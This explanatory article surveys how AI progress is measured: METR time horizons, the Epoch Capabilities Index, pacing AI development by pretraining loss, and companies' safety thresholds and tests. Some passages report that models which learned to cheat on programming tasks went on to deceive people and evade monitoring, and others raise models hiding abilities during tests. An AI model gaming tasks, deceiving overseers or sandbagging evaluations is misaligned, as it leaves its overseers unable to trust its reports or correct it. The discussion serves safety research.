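It is also unclear what a time horizon means for very long tasks. People usually collaborate on projects that take months, but every task in METR's older collection was self-contained. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with a manager's normal feedback, or that it can do so alone. According to the January note for METR, there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks that involve working with a person over time.

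### Do benchmarks match real work?

Naam's comparison with company data, which produced the gaps of 33 times at OpenAI and 41 times at Google, is the most direct attempt to measure how much METR's tidy tasks exaggerate AI ability. For the same models, he converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into time horizons and compared these with the models' performance inside the two companies. His figures imply real horizons, at 80% success, of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He thinks the gap comes from a selection effect, because computer-marked tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

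Such a gap could have causes other than exaggerated ability. One is that the two sides measure human time differently. METR counts a task as two hours long if a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do it in that time. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code might need far less time, so a "12-minute task" at OpenAI could count as a much longer task at METR.

Ability also varies a great deal between kinds of work. METR had already found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of requests to check on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. An average across such different tasks depends heavily on how many of each kind people assign.

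The choice of 80% also matters. Suppose that a model has the curve in the table above, but 15% of the jobs people give it are impossible, perhaps because the instructions omit something essential. Its chance of success is then 85% of what the curve gives. The 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 6.6, but the 80% horizon falls from 71 minutes to seven. A modest share of impossible jobs could therefore explain a tenfold gap at 80% and less than a twofold one at 50%. The 80% figure is also fragile because METR's two-parameter curve doesn't fit it separately, and according to the forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, METR's 80% horizons are off by a factor of about ten.

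OpenAI's own figures help to separate the two levels. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without help in March and October. The last two columns below are a rough calculation, which puts METR's kind of curve through the two success rates for each month:

| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
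|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons come from extending the curve well beyond the data, so they could easily be wrong. Still, October's 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes and hardly longer than March's. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in those seven months, doubling about every five months, but it is less than a fifth of the 12 hours that METR estimated for Opus 4.6, which came out months earlier. OpenAI's data support Naam on reliability, but also show rapid growth in the length of tasks that agents can do half the time.

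These data also have weaknesses. In OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company left out uncertain cases. The times humans would need for the tasks were estimates. Researchers also changed what they delegated as the agents improved. The success rates understate the agents' progress if researchers moved on to harder jobs, and overstate it if they learned which jobs suit an agent.

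In the earlier report, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from January to July. An agent that needs help can still be valuable. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the typical respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents, even though interviewees complained about the agents' research judgement.

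Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report that Naam uses, likewise finds that people remain involved in AI research. Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures, so Naam's comparison leaves out the company whose models may be furthest ahead.

Naam is right that nobody should treat a benchmark horizon as the length of task an AI can reliably do unsupervised. METR gives the same warning, and says that some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. But the company data measure something different from what METR measured, so they don't show that it measured its own tasks badly. What they measure matters more to an employer than to someone worried about an attacker who can try a task ten times and needs it to work once.

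### An order without a unit

Naam's conversion starts from the ECI, which combines results from about 50 benchmarks into one number for each model. Few models have taken all the tests, so averaging their scores would be unfair to those that took the hard ones. Epoch AI instead assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows another logistic curve:

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

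Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI has only the scores, so it estimates all three by finding the values that best fit those scores.

For example, suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 on two benchmarks. On the easier one, model A scores 27% and model B scores 73%, which puts B two units ahead. On the harder one, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%, which puts C two units ahead of B. C is therefore four units ahead of A, even though A and C never took the same test. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the scale to get convenient numbers. A score of 150 doesn't mean 50% more ability than a score of 100, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

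Differences in ECI don't have a consistent meaning the way differences in temperature do, because their size depends on the assumed curve. Under that curve, an improvement from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as much as one from 88% to 95%. A curve of a different shape might fit the scores about as well and make one of those steps larger. This would change the distances between models but mostly preserve their order.

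This matters for any claim that AI is accelerating. Here are four imaginary models, released a year apart:

| Model | Time horizon | Gain in hours | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | – | – |
| Second | 2 hours | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 4 hours | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth | 7 hours | 3 | 0.8 |

Progress is speeding up if we count hours and slowing down if we count doublings, and neither way of counting is a mistake. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger in hours than all the progress from the first language models to Opus 4.5. Yet it was 1.3 doublings, compared with at least 12 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

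The ECI and METR use the same formula if capability is taken as the logarithm of the time horizon and difficulty as the logarithm of the task's length. A roughly linear rise in ECI scores and an exponential rise in time horizons can therefore describe the same progress in different units.

Hours are a real unit, but equal steps in human time aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. As models pass through the two-to-30-minute range, their horizons will rise sharply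 even if their underlying ability grows at a constant pace.

The mix of tests can create the same illusion. Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI sped up in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. Many new benchmarks also appeared around then, mostly for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which these models are especially good at. The new tests could account for part of the acceleration, and might also explain why WeirdML, a single benchmark, showed none. But nobody has shown that they account for all of it, and a real improvement in reasoning would also look largest on tests of reasoning. The clearest check is to give old and new models the same tasks, but this works only until the new models can solve nearly all of them.

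## Can pretraining loss serve as a common measure of progress?

Pretraining loss still gives better models better scores, even though models have outgrown many benchmarks, because no model can predict every next token. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI companies compare their models by loss and use it to decide when to hold back. He also published figures for OpenAI's own models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, notes that the proposal came just after a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and a report on AI speeding up AI research had spooked many people in the industry.

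Under the proposal, developers would commit to common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself raised. Loss is hard to compare between companies, it is not tied to tests that people could act on, it leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

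### What the numbers mean

Pachocki argues that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He calls such a model a compressor, because prediction and compression are equivalent. A program that predicts a text well can store it in little space, since it needs to record only what it failed to predict. At GPT-4's loss, the average token takes about 1.3 bits to store.

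overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures. The last column below converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the right token:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
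| Where Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The improvement from 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for a model that does groundbreaking mathematics is larger than it looks, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. A typical passage of 100 tokens is about 3.3 million times as likely under the second model, which has a loss of 0.76, as under GPT-4.

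How much further the loss can fall depends on its floor, the lowest loss any model could reach on this text. If the floor were 0.5, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 37% of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.7, the same fall would have removed 71%, and no model could reach the lower part of Pachocki's window.

### The bend in 2026

The loss began falling faster around February 2026, where the two lines that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's figures meet. The first line falls by 0.022 a year and the second by 0.156. At the faster rate, a developer would get from a loss of 0.76 to Pachocki's window in five or six months, compared with about three years or more at the slower rate.

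The steep line is based on less than a year of data. Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, so the bend doesn't depend on it. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, that model's loss is even lower.

Before February, the loss also fell less steadily than the flat line suggests. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, almost as much as the total for all four years at 0.022 a year. After GPT-4 it hardly moved until GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. The old pace therefore averages one quick drop and a long plateau, and the recent pace looks seven times as fast partly because the plateau was so flat. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year.

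OpenAI may simply have been catching up. The forum user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing power that it previously couldn't use well. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but thinks Cotra and Denain should have treated it as the default explanation.

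The catching-up explanation fits the plateau well, and it predicts that a company will slow down once it has caught up. If AI is speeding up the research, the steep decline could continue. Pachocki thinks another burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, says he expects AI to contribute to them. One more year of figures would help separate these explanations, though a slowdown in 2027 followed by an AI-driven burst would be hard to distinguish from two rounds of catching up.

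### Could the bend come from the test?

OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of code from its own software. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that developers now emphasize code more in training than they used to. The models could have become much better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else, so the bend could be an artefact of the measurement.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* has the best evidence on this. Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models, which anyone can download, on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. Models that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others, and the choice of text made little difference to the results. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't remove it, because OpenAI may have shifted towards code more sharply than the developers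 of open models did. OpenAI could settle the matter by also publishing its models' loss on ordinary prose. It also admits that its held-out dataset is small.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could distort the curve too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same tokenizer, but GPT-4o used a newer one, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. Suppose a piece of code is 1,000 tokens long and a model's total loss on it is 910, or 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has a loss of 0.96 per token. An error like this could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It could not have produced a bend almost two years later unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

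Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of dates. That would show whether OpenAI got a lower loss by using more computation or by training more efficiently.

### Same loss, different abilities

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the figures, since companies rarely share them, and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

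The first is that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists OpenAI models with their losses and their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

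GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher because OpenAI trained it to reason. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

These scores come from a company using them to support its own argument, but Epoch AI publishes similar ones, 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3. According to Epoch, after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points per year, compared with six points per year for models that don't reason. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed for more than a year of that faster progress.

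The table also contains some evidence for using loss as a measure. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both non-reasoning models, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher. Loss can therefore be a useful guide when comparing models with similar post-training.

Even there, loss can mislead. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with lower perplexity, and therefore lower loss, isn't always the more accurate one. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long. One model gives the right token a probability of 60% every time, so its first choice is always right, and its average loss per token is 0.511. A second model gives the right token 95% nine times and 1% once. Its loss is slightly lower, at 0.507, because its higher confidence on nine tokens outweighs its mistake on the tenth, but that mistake makes it fail the task.

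### How much progress would continue at a fixed loss?

Ivanov tried to estimate how much ability can grow while loss stays the same. The data were 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a model's ECI score to two quantities, the loss $\ell$ of its base model and its release date $t$ in years:

$$\text{ECI} = a - b\,\ell + c\,t$$

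With loss adjusted for differences between tokenizers, the constant $c$, the yearly gain at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). If two base models have the same loss and developers release the finished versions a year apart, the later one should score about seven points higher. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year, so the gain at fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

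The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, and small changes in method made little difference. When Ivanov restricted the data more severely, for example to the models of a single company, the estimate moved more, but 52% stayed within the error bars.

If the result applies to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov thinks that slowdown may still be worthwhile, but doubts whether the figure would hold under a cap. Companies would probably move researchers and computing power from pretraining to post-training, which would then improve faster than it did in these data.

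OpenAI's history gives another reason to think that 52% could be too low. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, the capability score rose by 22 points at almost constant loss, about three and a half times Ivanov's yearly rate. Kaplan chose a pair of models that made his point, and the two capability scales aren't identical. But all of Ivanov's models were already reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the gain from introducing reasoning and would also leave out the gain from the next invention of that kind.

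### Comparing one company with another

OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models on their own code, so a loss of 0.76 at one doesn't correspond to a loss of 0.76 at the other. As oaoage explains, only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Comparing slopes may be enough for a company that wants to pace itself, but a limit shared by both companies would require them to use the same test.

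Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset. Loss would have to be measured per character or byte instead of per token, because models use different tokenizers. The dataset would also need many kinds of text. Paloma, a benchmark that Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) helped to build, measures loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code because a model's loss on one kind may not predict its loss on others.

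A shared test would still favour the company whose training data most resembled it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on data collections from different years. Because loss on one fixed dataset wouldn't have compared the models fairly, they used the average score on ten relatively easy benchmarks, although those scores were noisier. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were tiny by current standards, but if data matters that much for large models too, then changes in training data are a main source of progress and also make losses hard to compare.

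### What would companies do under a limit?

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that companies could easily evade a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never wrote the letter Z would give zero probability to every word containing it, so its loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

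An auditor would notice a missing letter. For subtler tricks, Larsen and colleagues suggest auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company has hidden. The harder cases involve no clear dishonesty. A company might train a model to predict several tokens at once, or change its tokenizer, for good technical reasons. Either could raise the measured loss, and it isn't obvious whether that would count as cheating.

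The third drawback Kaplan gives is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, the Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026) cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

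Larsen and colleagues reply that progress outside pretraining makes the proposal incomplete, and that the proposal would be harmful only if it crowded out better rules. This doesn't fully answer Kaplan, who worries that a cap would make each further gain in ability more dangerous. The size of that effect depends on how much more effort companies could shift from pretraining to other methods. They were already investing heavily in reinforcement learning without a cap, so a cap may increase that investment only modestly. But Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that current base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

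A cap would also let unused progress build up, because companies could keep finding better ways to pretrain models while they waited for permission to use them. Suppose that a cap held the loss at 0.76 for a year, while research continued at the pace of 2026. When the cap ended, a company could train a model with a loss of about 0.60. That single step would skip Pachocki's window entirely and lower the loss by slightly more than the whole drop from GPT-4 to 0.76. The cap would have turned steady progress into a jump. Research would probably go more slowly under a cap, because companies couldn't test their ideas on the largest models, but the jump could still be big. The unused methods could also leak or be stolen, which would help companies that had never agreed to the cap.

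Larsen and colleagues accept all this and still favour the proposal. They argue that almost every way of slowing AI lets something build up, and that the delay is worthwhile unless the harm from the later burst outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Companies might also lift the limit gradually or never lift it. They expect people to notice the worst cases of gaming and improve the rules. They would prefer a version that also restricts research on pretraining methods, but that would be harder to check because ideas are harder to observe than large training runs.

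Anthropic wants to track more than loss. Kaplan suggests also measuring a model's overall ability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He offers to share data with OpenAI and others. He worries most about recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) without human oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In it, the company also promised to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists similar access and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement among the principles that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario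 Amodei, proposes for legislation.

These measures track the danger more directly than loss does, but they are harder to quantify. METR's attempt to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took eleven weeks and left a wide range of plausible answers. A model that can evade monitoring may also be able to hide that ability during a test. Loss can be measured with a single calculation, and once auditors have ruled out tampering, most remaining disagreement would be about how to interpret the result.

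### Where would the limit go?

Larsen and colleagues aren't troubled that loss isn't tied to particular abilities, because they think companies should slow down now. Freezing at today's loss doesn't require knowing what a model could do at a loss of 0.70. Pachocki's plan for a series of limits does require this kind of knowledge, because someone has to decide which limit comes before which danger and whether a given milestone in monitoring is enough to justify crossing that limit.

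We can't tell from the published figures whether pretraining loss can serve as a common measure of progress. OpenAI's models became able to reason and work as agents while the loss was nearly flat. Then the loss fell quickly, and at about 0.76 a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. People discovered this by training the model and using it. Even someone who had foreseen the fast drop and predicted the loss to two decimal places would not have known from the curve that this would happen at 0.76 rather than at 0.85 or 0.65. Post-training also contributed to the ability, so another model with the same loss might not have it.

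Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 has the same gap, because "transformative" could describe a new medicine or a new way to break into power stations, and a safety team would prepare for them very differently. Companies could make such forecasts more useful by listing, before they train a model, the tasks they expect it to solve and the tasks they expect it to fail.

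## How should safety planning use measurements that contain errors?

In May 2025, Anthropic could not tell whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It had ruled this out for all its earlier models. It released Opus 4 with the safeguards it had planned for a model that definitely had the ability. These included classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous questions and answers, and tighter security to stop anyone stealing the model. Anthropic called the safeguards a precaution and said it had not established that Opus 4 needed them.

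OpenAI had the same problem in August 2026 with Astra, a model it was still developing. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's tests could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's highest danger level for hacking. OpenAI tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. After further tests, it announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

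When they couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, both companies acted as if the model had it. This is sensible when a measurement is unreliable and a mistake could be disastrous, but it is much easier to do if the safeguards already exist. Anthropic had published plans for its safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. OpenAI was less ready. It reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that eleven days after the first announcement, a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

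### Thresholds, test dates and margins

A safety framework is a company's published plan for preventing AI catastrophes. It usually lists capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company says stronger safeguards are necessary.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current on Anthropic's website in December, sets thresholds for AI that could help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage important work, or automate research. For known weapons, the company plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as those it introduced with Opus 4. It would consider the research threshold met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress had doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further.

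OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two levels of capability. At the High level, a model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical level, a model could open up entirely new routes, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development too. For hacking, Critical means a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

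Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (revised in September 2025) sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Its tests have lower "alert thresholds", which should flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing.

Most of these thresholds describe what people could do with a model, or what it could do by itself, rather than a test score. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed one. Someone therefore has to judge what the scores mean, and that judgement can be wrong even if the scores are accurate.

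The companies also differ in when they test. Anthropic originally aimed to test every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late because staff wanted to bring out the models' abilities better, and it then extended the interval to six months. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. OpenAI tests new models and major updates rather than testing on a fixed schedule. Google DeepMind promises to test regularly but doesn't set an interval.

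None of the three now publishes a numerical safety margin. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold scale-up away from danger, a margin called the "scaling buffer". In October 2024, the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict abilities confidently enough, and that it had relied on rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was small while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

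A fixed buffer also gives less time as progress speeds up. Anthropic's policy uses the example of a year in which training compute and efficiency each grow threefold, a ninefold scale-up in all. At that pace, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months. If the pace doubled, to 81-fold a year, it would last about five months.

In practice, OpenAI's margin is the gap between its High and Critical ratings. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for hacking, which gave it some warning, but not enough to have every safeguard in place when Astra arrived.

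### How early to start

A company can work out its own margin from the growth of abilities during a response delay. Let $H$ be the time horizon at which a model becomes dangerous, $L$ the months needed to prepare safeguards, and $T$ the months in which horizons double. Let $e$ be the possible error, meaning that the true horizon could be $e$ times as long as the measured one. The company then has to start work at a measured horizon of

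$$h = \frac{H}{e \times 2^{L/T}}$$

Suppose the dangerous horizon is 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and safeguards take 12 months. METR's horizons could be too short by a factor of 2.3 if its human times were systematically wrong. Testing only every six months can also add up to six months to the delay, because a model may pass the starting point just after a test. This table adds each problem in turn:

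| What the margin has to cover | Start at, if horizons double every 3.6 months | Start at, if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 hours | 160 hours |
| A 12-month delay | 16 hours | 49 hours |
| The delay and the measurement error | 7 hours | 21 hours |
| The delay, the error and six months between tests | 2 hours | 12 hours |

If danger began at a time horizon of 160 hours, METR's latest estimate of up to 27 hours for public models would mean that a company should already have started preparing, even if horizons doubled only every seven months. Nobody has shown that danger begins at 160 hours, and the right threshold would differ from one danger to another.

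With the faster doubling time, the delay matters more than the error. With a perfect measurement, the company could wait until the horizon reached 16 hours instead of 7. If it cut the delay from 12 months to six, it could wait until 22 hours, even with the error. The time between tests also matters more than the error, because horizons grow about 3.2-fold in six months. A company with a limited budget might therefore gain more from preparing safeguards in advance or running rougher tests more often than from making each test more precise.

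If the measurement is right, the margin makes a company prepare its safeguards earlier than necessary. With the faster doubling time, a company that starts at a measured horizon of 7 hours will have them ready about four months before it needs them. If the measured horizon was 2.3 times too long instead of too short, they will be ready almost nine months early. This is a real drawback, but it may be a small one if most of the work would be necessary eventually.

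A company can also start later if it is willing to hold a model back until the safeguards are ready. The margin then has to cover only the measurement error and the time between tests.

### Acting on a forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a kind of margin, because the company counts a doubling that it "observes or expects". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the company's decision to declare the threshold met through three versions of a document it filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

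It makes sense to act before the trend is clear. A benchmark shows faster progress only after researchers have built a better model, so by the time the trend is clear, the research behind it is months old. Waiting for certainty would also have been difficult because informed people disagreed about the evidence. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. Cotra, using only METR's public report and Anthropic's policy, concluded in early November that it already had. METR says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

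But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Zinner notes that METR's list of evidence it could not share includes forecasts for future models, and that Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Anthropic had little to gain from saying it had met the threshold, but a company could make an equally vague forecast that it would stay below one. Forecasts therefore need outside review at least as much as test results do.

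Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to specific steps. It plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and models. If it redacts so much of a Risk Report that readers can't judge its conclusions, it must give at least one outside reviewer an almost complete version. In November, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

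### What is a test worth?

A test is useful only if its result could change what someone does. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, and holding back any model would do 10 units of harm through lost revenue and benefits to users. Without a test, releasing the model has an expected harm of 20 units, so the developer should hold it back and accept the loss of 10.

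A perfect test would let the developer hold back only the dangerous models. The expected cost would be 20% of 10, or 2, so the test would be worth 8. Real tests sometimes miss dangerous models and flag safe ones:

| Test | Dangerous models it misses | Safe models it flags | Expected cost | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10 | – |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 2 | 8 |
| Good | 20% | 10% | 6.4 | 3.6 |
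| Poor | 50% | 10% | 10 | 0 |

With the good test, the developer holds back 24% of models (16% that are dangerous and 8% that are safe), for a loss of 2.4 units. Another 4% of models are dangerous but pass, which adds 4 units of expected harm.

The poor test is worth nothing because a pass doesn't make release safe enough. If $p$ is the initial chance of danger, $m$ the share of dangerous models that the test misses, and $f$ the share of safe ones that it flags, the chance that a model is dangerous after passing is

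$$\frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

For the poor test this is 12%. Release is worthwhile only below 10%, the point where the expected harm equals the cost of holding back. The developer should therefore hold the model back whatever the result, as it would have done without testing. A developer that released every model that passed would have an expected cost of 11.8, which is worse than having no test.

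In this example, a test has value only if it misses fewer than 40% of dangerous models. Misses also reduce its value more than false alarms do. The good test's value would fall by 1.8 if it missed 30% of dangerous models instead of 20%, but by only 0.8 if it flagged 20% of safe models instead of 10%.

A test's value also depends on what the developer believed beforehand. If the developer initially put the chance of danger at 5%, it would release the model without a test. The poor test would then be worth 1.3, because a flag would change that decision. A rough test can therefore be useful for raising an alarm about a model that everyone expects to be safe, even if it is not good enough to clear a model that people already have reason to fear.

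The miss rate is the hardest number to find. Developers have few models that they know to be dangerous, so they can't just count how many a test catches. They could train a model to hide an ability and see whether testers find it, but a model that learned to hide one by itself might do so differently.

### Predicting how much a model would help an attacker

The most direct test of danger from misuse is an experiment with people, like RAND's trial of plans for biological attacks, but such trials can take months or longer. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to reuse them. They want researchers to measure "harmful capability uplift", which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with ordinary tools such as web search:

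$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

An uplift of 1 means the model makes no difference, and 5 means people do five times as well with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all promised to track something like this, but with different tasks and methods, so nobody can compare their results. Vaccaro and colleagues would also have the AI attempt the task alone, to show whether people contribute anything or just pass on its answer.

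Once researchers have enough of these trials, they could fit a formula that predicts uplift from a model's scores on benchmarks $B_1$ to $B_n$:

$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

Each $\beta$ is how much predicted uplift rises per extra point on that benchmark. For a minor model update, the developer would run only the benchmarks, which are much cheaper. It would repeat the human trial occasionally as a check, or if the predicted uplift exceeded a limit set in advance.

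This is a sensible use of a rough measurement, because the formula is used only to decide when to run the expensive test. The formula's main weakness is the shortage of trials. With ten trials and ten benchmarks, it could fit past results perfectly and still fail to predict new ones. It also assumes that uplift rises linearly with benchmark scores, but success at a long task can stay near zero and then climb steeply. The formula would also stop working once the benchmarks were saturated.

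Raising the success rate from 1% to 5% and raising it from 15% to 75% are both fivefold uplifts, but the second would produce far more successful attacks. If nobody succeeds without AI, the uplift ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model gives people an entirely new ability, but an infinite value can't go into the formula.

Researchers also can't ethically ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they have to use a safer task and show that performance on it predicts performance on the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a substitute should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks, which could still leave nearly three quarters unexplained.

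They also want to reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, where researchers mainly try to avoid reporting effects that don't exist. Since missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters, such as a fivefold one. By a standard approximation, that takes about 30 people in each group if AI raises the success rate from 10% to 50%, but about 220 if the rise is from 2% to 10%. A small trial that finds no significant difference shows very little, so to claim that a model is safe, researchers would have to show that any uplift lies within limits they set beforehand.

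### How good are the companies' plans?

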